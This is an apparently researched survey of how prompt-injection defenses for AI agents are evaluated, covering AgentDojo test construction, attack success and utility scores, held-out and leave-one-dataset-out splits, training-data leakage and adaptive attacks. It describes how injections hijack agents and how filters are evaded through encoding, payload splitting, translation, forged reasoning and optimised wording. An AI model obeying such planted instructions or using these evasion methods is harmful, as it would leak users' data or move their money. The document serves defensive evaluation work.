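# Held-out and adaptive testing of prompt-injection defenses for AI agents

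## Prompt injection, the defenses against it and how they are scored

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as if they came from someone entitled to give it orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. The security organization OWASP ranks the attack first among risks to applications that use language models. The stakes have grown since 2022 because companies now deploy models as agents, which carry out a user's tasks by calling tools. Agents read mail, edit files, book hotels and make payments, so a successful injection can now move money or leak documents, whereas earlier it only produced bad text.

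Greater capability alone has not made models robust to prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, a substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did, and agents rarely refused explicitly.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the cycle that nearly all agents follow. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the parameters. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

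Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model calls a tool to read the file, which adds the bill's text to the context, and then calls a payment tool with the amount and account from the bill. Someone other than the user wrote that text, but it is now in the same context as the user's request, and the agent needs some of it to make the payment.

Ordinary software can prevent this sort of mixing. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, and a programmer can use a parameterized query to guarantee that the engine never runs data as a command. David C explains that a language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV instructing it to approve the application, the model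 receives both instructions as text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can manipulate into using their privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw as completely as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

Developers wrap each part of the context in role tags, which label it as system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning or tool output, and they train models to give each role its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the distinctions between roles persist inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.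 They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. In the model they studied most closely, text in the style of model reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with everything inside user tags, so style outweighed the tags.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal representation of the injected text was least like that of a user's message to 70% when it was most like one. This is a correlation, but another experiment by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a cause. They took an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning and rewrote the forged text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

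### Who attacks whom

Three attacks have overlapping names but differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules set by the model's developer, typically to obtain harmful information. In direct prompt injection, the user attacks an application by typing text that overrides its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting malicious text where an agent may read it, such as in a web page, an email or a hotel review. The user may never see this text.

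People regularly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about the subject, complained of seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. Researchers also define the terms differently. Ye and colleagues classify attacks by channel, and count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message impersonates a more privileged role. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe that jailbreaks usually concern content harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, through stolen data, deleted files or unauthorized mail. The distinction matters in practice because safeguards against one do not necessarily work against the other: in *INFUSE*, safety classifiers designed for chat did poorly on instructions planted in an agent's surroundings.

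From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind, which is the kind used against agents. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical one, in which the user, the agent's developer and the model's provider are all honest. The attacker can insert or alter text in an outside source that the agent reads, but cannot change the system prompt or the user's message, or relabel the planted text as coming from a trusted role.

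### Families of defense

Surveys classify the defenses in different ways. Wang and colleagues sort 41 defense papers by where the defense intervenes: 18 act on the model's input or output text, 7 on the model itself, and 16 on the agent's actions. The five families below follow that order, except that checks relying on a secret form a separate family because they fail differently.

*Prompt-level defenses* change only the wording around untrusted text. Spotlighting marks outside content with delimiters or other transformations and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool output. Both need few resources and no retraining.

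*Filters* are separate models or programs that inspect what the agent is about to read and flag or remove suspected injections. Many, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector, are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Others use a full language model to find the injected passage and remove it.

*Models trained to ignore injected instructions* have the defense in their weights. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to an input that contains an injection, one that does the user's task and one that does the injected task, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

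*Checks that rely on a secret* plant something the attacker supposedly does not know. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes known-answer detection, in which a detector model must repeat a hidden string while ignoring the suspect text. If it fails, something in the text has diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request cannot have caused them.

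*System-level defenses* limit which actions an agent may take or where untrusted data may flow. CaMeL, for example, separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that handles outside data, so that planted text cannot rewrite the plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, point out that such a defense need not recognize an injection at all, but does need a clear specification of what the user wanted done. (They file trained models under this heading too.)

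### How AgentDojo builds a test case

Much of the evidence on these defenses comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments: an office workspace (mail, calendar and files), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. In each, the agent can call tools that read and change the environment's state, such as the messages in the inbox or the transactions in the account.

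A test case needs four things. The *user task* is the user's legitimate request, such as paying a bill in a named file. The *injection task* is what the attacker wants instead or as well, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The *place of injection* is a slot in the environment's data that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read while completing the user task. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the benchmark can find slots in the outputs of those tools. The *check* consists of two short programs that run when the agent finishes. One inspects the final state and the agent's answer to decide whether the agent completed the user task, and the other decides whether it carried out the injection task.

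Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Later work has found flaws in some of the checks, but the design has become the common reference.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9. That makes 97 user tasks and 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security cases. A newer version, which Chen and colleagues use, has the same 97 user tasks but 949 security cases, so percentages from different years are not always based on the same cases.

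### The basic scores

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injection task. An agent that did nothing would have an ASR of zero, so the rate should be read alongside a measure of usefulness. Clean utility (Debenedetti and colleagues call it benign utility) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no injection present. Utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection present.

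In the original AgentDojo tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defense had a clean utility of 69%, a utility under attack of 50% and an ASR of 48%. Command R+, another model of that time, also had no added defense, and its ASR was about 1%. However, it completed only a quarter of the user tasks, and a model that struggles with its user's tasks will often struggle with an attacker's as well.

Filters have two further scores because they decide whether to flag each input before the agent acts. Jia and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, and the false negative rate as the share of injected inputs that it lets through.

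An invented example shows how the five scores are related. An office agent has 20 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, and pairing each user task with each injection task gives 100 attacked cases. In every run, the agent reads one document after a filter removes any passage it flags.

In the 20 clean runs, the filter flags a harmless passage twice, and the agent fails both tasks because it lacks the flagged text. The agent completes 15 of the other 18 tasks. In the 100 attacked runs, the filter catches 90 injections and misses 10. The agent completes the user task in 60 of the 90 runs where the filter catches the injection. In the 10 runs where the filter misses it, the agent carries out the injection task 6 times and completes the user task 5 times, including 2 runs in which it does both.

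| Score | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility | 15 of 20 clean runs | 75% |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 harmless documents | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 100 injected documents | 10% |
| Attack success rate | 6 of 100 attacked runs | 6% |
| Utility under attack | 60 + 5 of 100 attacked runs | 65% |

The ASR is lower than the false negative rate because the agent ignored four of the injections that reached it. Whether to count the two runs in which the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's is a matter of convention. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user task without adversarial side effects, which would exclude those runs and give a utility of 63%.

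Suppose a second attacker pursues the same five goals in different words, and the filter misses 80 of the 100 injections. If the agent still obeys 60% of those that get through, the ASR rises from 6% to 48%, and the false negative rate from 10% to 80%. Clean utility and the false positive rate don't change, because neither is measured on attacks. An ASR therefore depends on both the defense and the attack, and is incomplete when quoted for the defense alone.

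### Access and the static test

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states, and can therefore compute how each small change to the injected text would affect the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs or only the finished text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker learns only whether the injection worked. An attacker without any access to the model may still know how the defense works, for example from reading the paper that describes it.

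A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defense being tested. AgentDojo includes several such attacks, which are hand-written templates that the benchmark fills in with the goal of the injection task. Defense papers commonly report results on the most effective of these templates. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any one specific attack. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use automated optimization to find effective wording, yet defense papers and benchmarks still mostly test against hand-written templates.

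A defense can score well on a static test for different reasons. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognizes a web page as outside data, and so ignores commands in it however they are phrased, from one that has learned to recognize familiar attacks. Both would score well against a familiar template, but only the first would also resist an unfamiliar one. The model may also resist the attack without any defense. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard template succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defense installed, so any defense added to that model would get a near-perfect score even if it did nothing.

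Chen and colleagues built Meta-SecAlign by further training Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on the SecAlign pattern. The training set had about 19,000 examples, all of them general instructions with simple simulated injections and none of them agent tasks. To preserve usefulness, they changed the earlier recipe by varying where in the data the injection appeared and by using the model's own answers as the examples of good and bad responses. On AgentDojo, with the strongest of the built-in templates, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.9%, or about 18 of 949 cases, compared with 14.7% for the same model without this training. Clean utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5%.

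Nasr and colleagues retested the defense on AgentDojo with an attack that searched for wording that worked against it. They measured an ASR of 96%, about fifty times the 2% that the defense's developers first reported. The 96% is also more than six times what the standard template achieved against the model with no protective training, so most of the difference cannot come from the training having failed; the template was a weak attack from the start. Chen and colleagues do not dispute the vulnerability, and a 2026 revision of their paper lists strong adaptive attacks among its limitations.

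## Held-out test data: what must be kept out of training

A defense can get a low ASR because the attack is weak or because the test overlaps with the material used to build the defense. For example, a filter could store the exact text of every injection in AgentDojo and block any passage that contains one. Its ASR on the benchmark would be 0% and it would never flag a harmless document, but changing one word of an attack would defeat it.

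The usual safeguard of building a filter on a random 80% of the cases and scoring it on the other 20% would not expose this filter. AgentDojo's 240 workspace cases share just 6 injection tasks, and a template filled in with the same goal produces the same text each time. One template therefore produces only six different injections, with 40 copies of each. A random 80% will almost certainly include all six, and the filter will block every attack in the remaining 20%. The tester has to divide the cases by injection task, or remove the duplicates first, so that the strings in the test are new.

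A filter may learn to recognize the sentences that a template puts around the attacker's goal. Testing with new goals does not reveal this, because the surrounding sentences stay the same. The test needs a template that the developer did not use.

A filter can also learn the formatting of a dataset. If the developer takes all the attacks from a collection of hostile emails and all the harmless text from a collection of general-knowledge questions, the filter can score perfectly by flagging anything with a subject line. The developer would discover this by testing on a different dataset, particularly one that contains harmless emails, but not by testing on new templates from the same email collection, since those would have subject lines too.

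### Held out with respect to what

A test set is held out with respect to a property, such as exact text, template, source dataset or type of attack, if the test set and the material used to build the defense share no values of that property. A test set can be held out with respect to exact text but not template, so the term "held-out data" is vague unless the developer names the property.

| What the split keeps apart | A shortcut it exposes | What training and test may still share |
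|---|---|---|
| Rows, after removing duplicates | Stored strings | Templates, datasets, attack types |
| Templates, or families of paraphrases | Fixed wording around the attacker's goal | Datasets, attack types |
| Source datasets | Formatting and style peculiar to one collection | Attack types that several datasets contain |
| Attack types | Features of one technique, such as encoded text | Formatting, tasks, environments |
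| User tasks and environments | Familiar tools, documents and output formats | Attack wording and attack types |
| Dates | Anything learned from the test after its publication | Older techniques that the test reuses |

"Material used to build the defense" includes training examples and any data developers use to set a filter's threshold (the score above which it flags an input), word a defensive prompt or choose between versions. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small filter for Russian and English. The team used results on three development sets, none of them a training set, to help decide which versions to keep. They left a fourth set, of 156 Russian dialogues, unopened until the model was final, and scored it once. The filter missed 9.0% of the attacks in that set, compared with 11.4% and 20.6% of harmful requests in two of the development sets. It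 also flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% in those two sets. The safe replies in the fourth set were mostly role-play, so the increase may reflect unfamiliar content more than repeated use of the development sets.

Developers tend to think of held-out data as held-out attacks, so they can easily overlook false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept each source prompt in the same part of the data as its paraphrases and disguised versions, then froze the parts and published checksums so that anyone could detect a later change. Filters they trained on one part had an F1 score above 0.98 on another. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged).

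A filter with that score still flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim took from other public collections. They chose difficult prompts about security-related subjects, so this figure does not estimate everyday false alarms. They then tried every threshold for each of five training runs, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding the false positive rate on the outside prompts to 10% or less. Adding harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on 600 test prompts written to similar guidelines, but most of the false alarms on the outside prompts remained.

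### Withholding whole attack types

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, November 2026) compares two data splits for the same filter. It uses 5,441 synthetic prompts, most of which imitate an application that gives a model a task and a document. Akhi built these from 12 task templates and 48 short documents, and added either a hijacking instruction or a harmless one. Both kinds appear inside the document and after it, so a filter can't identify attacks from their position. The other prompts include standalone attacks, ordinary questions, and harmless requests that use words common in attacks, such as "ignore".

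Akhi trained a filter three times with different random seeds, starting from DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model that several published filters also start from. The filter scored 100% every time when tested on a random 10% of the training pool.

The other test had 1,229 prompts, of which 811 were attacks. Akhi kept three attack types out of training entirely: obfuscation (encoding or disguising the instruction), payload splitting (dividing it into pieces), and attacks in other languages. These types made up 488 of the 811 attacks, though only eight of those were in other languages. Accuracy averaged 75.5% across runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

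In the random split, 70.1% of the test rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row, which Akhi says may have contributed to the perfect score. This overlap is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap. Prompts built around a document open with the developer's task, which attacks and harmless prompts share, so a familiar opening does not reveal the label. The harder test also had new documents and new attack wording throughout, and the filter still caught every attack of the types it had trained on.

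In a repeat of the experiment, the filter missed only attacks of the withheld types, so new wording alone caused no misses. Among the withheld types, it caught 18.2% of the obfuscated attacks and 88.1% of the split ones. The random split could not have shown these misses because its test rows contained none of the withheld types.

A fixed rule that flags every input gives some perspective on these scores. Two-thirds of the test prompts are attacks, so the rule is right 66.0% of the time. Its recall is 100% and its precision 66.0%, which gives an F1 of

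2 × 0.660 × 1 / (0.660 + 1) = 79.5%.

The trained filter had a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 65.7%, for an F1 of 77.9%. A rule that blocked every document an agent tried to read would have had a higher F1. F1 doesn't count harmless inputs that are correctly passed, so indiscriminate flagging scores too well whenever attacks make up most of the test. The same rule would get an F1 of 84.4% on the collection of benchmarks in Goehausen and Sousa (2026), *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation report on its own detector.

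Akhi then tried to close the gap. Training on only a quarter of the rows made no clear difference (76.2%), and neither did changing the size of the model. Adding 24 examples of the withheld types, 15 obfuscated and 9 split, raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of the remaining attacks of those two types and all 418 harmless prompts. Adding 48 or 120 examples instead brought no further gain.

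To check whether the filter had only learned the templates in the 24 examples, Akhi drew the examples from some of the encodings and phrasings and tested on attacks that used only the others. Accuracy was 97.6%, and the filter caught every attack. Judged by this template split, the filter had learned something general.

The filter had largely learned that encoded text is malicious. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts in new formats, half of them harmless. On these, the 24 training examples raised detection of obfuscated attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but they also reduced the share of harmless encoded prompts that the filter let through from 92.0% to 9.3%. All 24 examples were attacks, and the training data had no harmless prompts in those forms. The main test had none either, so the 96.5% result could not show that the filter was blocking harmless encoded prompts.

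### A test held out for one detector and not another

Akhi also ran three published detectors on the harder test without retraining them. ProtectAI v2, which starts from DeBERTa-v3-base as Akhi's own filter does, scored 93.6%, 18 points more than that filter. It caught all 300 obfuscated attacks and 99.4% of the split ones, but only about 80% of the plainer attacks, all of which Akhi's filter caught.

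ProtectAI released its v2 detector in 2024, before Akhi's prompts existed, so the prompts cannot have been in its training data. But Akhi withheld the three attack types only from the filter trained for the study and had no control over ProtectAI's training data. Akhi considers the results consistent with that data covering more attack types. If it did, the test was held out by row and by date for ProtectAI v2 but not by attack type, and 93.6% and 75.5% measure different things.

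This reading is supported by the harmless encoded prompts, of which ProtectAI v2 passed only 12%, much like Akhi's filter after the 24 examples. ProtectAI v2 seems to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, which gives a perfect score on a test with no harmless encoded text. It caught 36.7% of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset released by the company deepset. Deepset's own detector caught 98.3% of them, but deepset had trained it on the rest of that dataset. On Akhi's test, that detector flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

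### Leaving out a whole dataset

A developer with several datasets can hold out each of them in turn. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the score for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The developer repeats this for every dataset and reports the separate scores, a pooled score, or both. Ordinary cross-validation also rotates the test data, but it typically divides all the rows at random into five parts, so each part contains rows from every dataset.

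In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The attacks include jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests as well as prompt injections. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Fomin measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

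Cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and the official test sets that came with six of the datasets gave 0.997. When the dataset being tested was left out of training entirely, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other models, and the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for the best of them and from 0.998 to 0.829 for the worst. A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the classifier wrongly ranks 88 in 1,000 pairs of attack and harmless input, up from 4 in 1,000.

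Results varied a good deal around the averages, both by dataset and by underlying model. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Of the attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool responses, the classifier caught 98.9% using activations from Llama and none using activations from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B.

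To test whether formatting explains why a classifier needs to have trained on the same dataset, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the activations, and 89.1% of the time using the activations directly. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two closely related ones, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so for those 11, identifying the dataset also identifies the label.

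This shows that the shortcut was available, but not how much the classifier relied on it. Fomin found 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets being in training, and removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data also failed to close the gap. One removed the activation directions that best identified the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Some of what identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks, so developers can't simply delete it.

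Fomin also held out entire categories, such as all the harmful requests or all the indirect injections. This lowered the pooled AUC by another 2.8 points, but the effect varied by category. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are similar and training on one had helped the classifier on the other. Average accuracy on indirect injection barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, but individual datasets changed in opposite directions. Accuracy on LLMail, one of the three datasets in that category, rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also left out of training, which Fomin attributes to the removal of a confounding signal.

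The result of a leave-one-dataset-out test depends on which datasets the developer collects. If two datasets came from the same generator or share an attack method, a defense tested on one has still been trained on similar examples from the other.

### How much of the benchmark was in the training data

Outsiders cannot run a leave-one-dataset-out test on a detector that is already trained. They can search its training data for the benchmark, but only if the developer has published that data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) examined 15 detectors and found only two that could be checked this way.

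One was PIGuard, a small classifier that performs well on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and programming answers. Liu removed differences in spacing and capitalization, then searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the search gave these results:

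| Material from BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Training-half attacks written for text | 87% (65 of 75) |
| Training-half attacks written for code | 12% (6 of 50) |
| All test-half attacks | 0% (none of 125) |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code documents | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

PIGuard's developers thus kept to BIPIA's official split between training and test attacks. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of all BIPIA attacks and 95.1% of those in the test half. Excluding the attacks it had trained on lowered its score by less than three points.

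That small drop is weak evidence that the overlap was harmless, because the two halves came from the same generator and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. The test half has different rows but otherwise closely resembles the training half. Liu therefore also tested PIGuard on AgentDojo, whose attack templates were not in PIGuard's training data. To get realistic inputs, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each user task, without a language model, once in the clean environment and once with injections planted. Any output that differed from its clean version counted as injected. At the same false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

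A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's text helps PIGuard find it inside a tool's output. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short standalone prompts. Liu planted all 62 in the product names of a simulated shop, using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other nine. There is no sign that the training helped, though nine attacks is a small sample.

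By contrast, Liu found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates in the five sources of agent-style injections used to train Horizon-Labs, the other detector with public data. Horizon-Labs still caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 100% of those in τ-bench, the best results in the study, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which look like the inputs in AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that overlap in attack strings matters much less. This explanation is plausible but not established, since only two detectors had training data open to inspection.

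Across the full set of detectors, scores transferred poorly between benchmarks. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and even between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was only 0.28, which is not statistically significant for so few detectors. Prismor, for example, caught 72.2% of injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench. Rankings by false positive rate agreed much better (0.67), so a detector that flags too many harmless tool outputs in one environment will probably do so in another.

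Liu could not search the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so Liu used dates to rule out memorization. The model's training data ends in December 2023, six months before the release of AgentDojo, so it cannot have memorized AgentDojo's injections. When prompted to judge whether a tool output contained an injection, it caught 55.3% of them at a 1% false positive rate. A date split does not require inspecting the training data, but it does not make the attack techniques new, since instructions to ignore earlier instructions were circulating well before 2023.

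### Deduplication and similarity checks

Developers can run such searches before training and remove what they find. The simplest check compares whole texts, usually through a hash (a short code computed from the text), and catches only exact copies. A near-duplicate check cuts each text into short overlapping pieces and measures how many pieces two texts share. Goehausen and Sousa use pieces of five characters and the Jaccard similarity,

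J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of pieces that texts A and B have in common divided by the number that occur in either. They group texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more and keep each group on one side of the split.

To estimate how much the near-duplicates raised F1, they run cross-validation twice, once with rows assigned to folds at random and once with each group of near-duplicates kept in the same fold. They subtract the second F1 from the first and call the difference the leakage premium. They acknowledge that if the data has no near-duplicates by their definition, the two runs are equivalent and the difference does not measure subtler overlap.

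Two of Goehausen and Sousa's other checks are weaker than they may appear. One shuffles the correct labels, scores the detector's existing predictions against them, and looks for results above chance. But shuffled labels have no relation to any predictions, so even a detector that had memorized every test row would score at chance. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels, which they describe as an option, is more informative. The other check trains a classifier to distinguish training rows from test rows, and treats the classifier's failure as a sign of a balanced split. This is useful for finding accidental differences between the two sets, but rows copied into both sets make them harder to distinguish, so a split with leaked test data would pass.

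Deduplication can also fail by removing too many harmless examples. Oblakov and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their training data, screened it for near-duplicates and compared it with their own evaluation sets. One early rule would have discarded 92–96% of the candidate rows. Another removed too many harmless prompts that the team had deliberately paired with attacks on the same subject. The stage that supplied most of the final data therefore deleted only exact matches of whole messages and flagged near matches without deleting them.

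An audit after training found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public benchmark, still overlapped with the training data, even though the benchmark had been on the list for removal. A Russian prompt-injection benchmark that was not on the list had a 27.1% overlap. The English version contains the same 4,417 attacks in translation, but the audit measured its overlap as 0.07%. The audit compares sequences of words, so it cannot recognize a translated attack.

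Oblakov and colleagues then rescored the filter without the overlapping test items. On Aegis-2.0, removing exact matches left F1 at 0.823, and the strictest cut lowered it to 0.809. On the Russian benchmark, the filter had missed only four attacks, so no removal could change its recall of 99.9% by much. They decline to treat that figure as independent evidence of generalization. A more basic limit of rescoring is that the filter keeps whatever it learned from the removed items, including any template they share with the items that remain.

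Retraining without the overlapping material avoids this problem. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepGuard* for a model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. They first compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the training example most similar to each test example. In each benchmark, at least 99.7% of the user instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to anything in training. Tool descriptions were more similar, and on one benchmark about 15% reached 0.90 when compared with part of the training data.

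Two tool descriptions can be highly similar because one is a copy of the other, or only because both tools do the same kind of thing, such as sending email. Embeddings can't be used to distinguish these cases, so Zheng and colleagues removed every training example with a tool above the similarity threshold, leaving 2,814 of 3,000, and trained again. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. The overlap does not seem to have inflated the original score, though a difference of a point or two could be chance, since only one model was trained on each dataset.

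A detector's results on one dataset can also be a poor guide to its results on another that shares no text with it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors after removing duplicates within and between the datasets, and found no remaining near-duplicates between datasets. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied it unchanged to the others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. They gave most of the missed attacks a near-zero probability of being attacks, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught them.

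### Attacks that do not respond to the defense

Every split described so far uses attacks that were fixed before the defense was tested. The score is an average over those attacks and predicts performance on others from a similar source. Fomin warns that a classifier may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it even when the gap between its cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results is small. Liu describes the detection rates in the 15-detector study as upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

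Meta-SecAlign's training included no agent tasks, so AgentDojo's user tasks, tools and environments were all held out, and its low ASR on the standard template was evidence that the training had carried over to a new setting. Nasr and colleagues still reached 96% ASR on the same benchmark by searching for effective wording. A test with less overlap with the training data would not have predicted that result, because the successful wording did not exist until the search produced it.

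The same holds for a filter that catches 99% of the attacks in a perfectly held-out test. An attacker who finds one phrasing the filter misses can use it every time.

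## What counts as a new type of attack

To hold out an attack type, a developer must first decide which attacks belong to the same type. If every rewording counts as a new type, nearly any defense will seem to generalize. But few test sets will contain an unseen type if a single type includes every attack that misleads the model about who is speaking. Researchers draw these boundaries differently, so the tests behind two reports of robustness to "unseen attacks" may differ greatly in difficulty.

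### Ways in which an attack can be new

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) represents an attack as a function that takes the injection task (the *goal*) and returns a text for each *place of injection*. The function implements the *technique*, which is how the text gets the agent to treat it as an instruction, for instance by claiming that the user's task is already finished. A tester can change the goal, place or technique without changing the other two. An attack can also be new only in *wording*, if it makes the same false claim in different sentences, or only in *time*, if the agent stores the injection and acts on it in a later session.

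A defense can fail when little changes about an injection except where it appears. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated attacker, describes training environments in which injections appear in different places, such as web pages, files in a coding project, tool outputs and screenshots.

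Changing several properties at once makes a failure hard to interpret. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an automated attacker that was trained on injections in browsing results and then tested with new goals in function-call results. This was a reasonable way to check whether the attacker's skill carried over. But if a developer tested a defense this way and the ASR rose, the developer could not tell whether the new goals or the new injection location caused the increase.

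### Hard cases: translations and new tools

The line between new wording and a new technique depends on the taxonomy. PIAtlas, the taxonomy in *SoK* (2026), classifies attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, and it lists other languages and encodings under obfuscation. Translating a known English injection into Finnish therefore adds a technique, even though the goal, the place and the false claim stay the same. PIAtlas also counts rewording with synonyms as a technique.

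In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) assign the label according to whether a particular reviewer could understand the instruction without translating or decoding it. The Finnish version is therefore new for a reviewer who reads only English, but not for one who also reads Finnish. This matters for defenses because an agent may be able to process a language that its filter cannot. However, a rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts stops both versions for the same reason.

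Chang and colleagues separate two kinds of attack only if the difference affects which defenses work, what a defense must observe, or what it must assume. This is a sensible test of whether a distinction matters, but a developer may not know in advance which differences will matter to a new defense. PIAtlas does not depend on the defense, so it is more useful for comparing tests.

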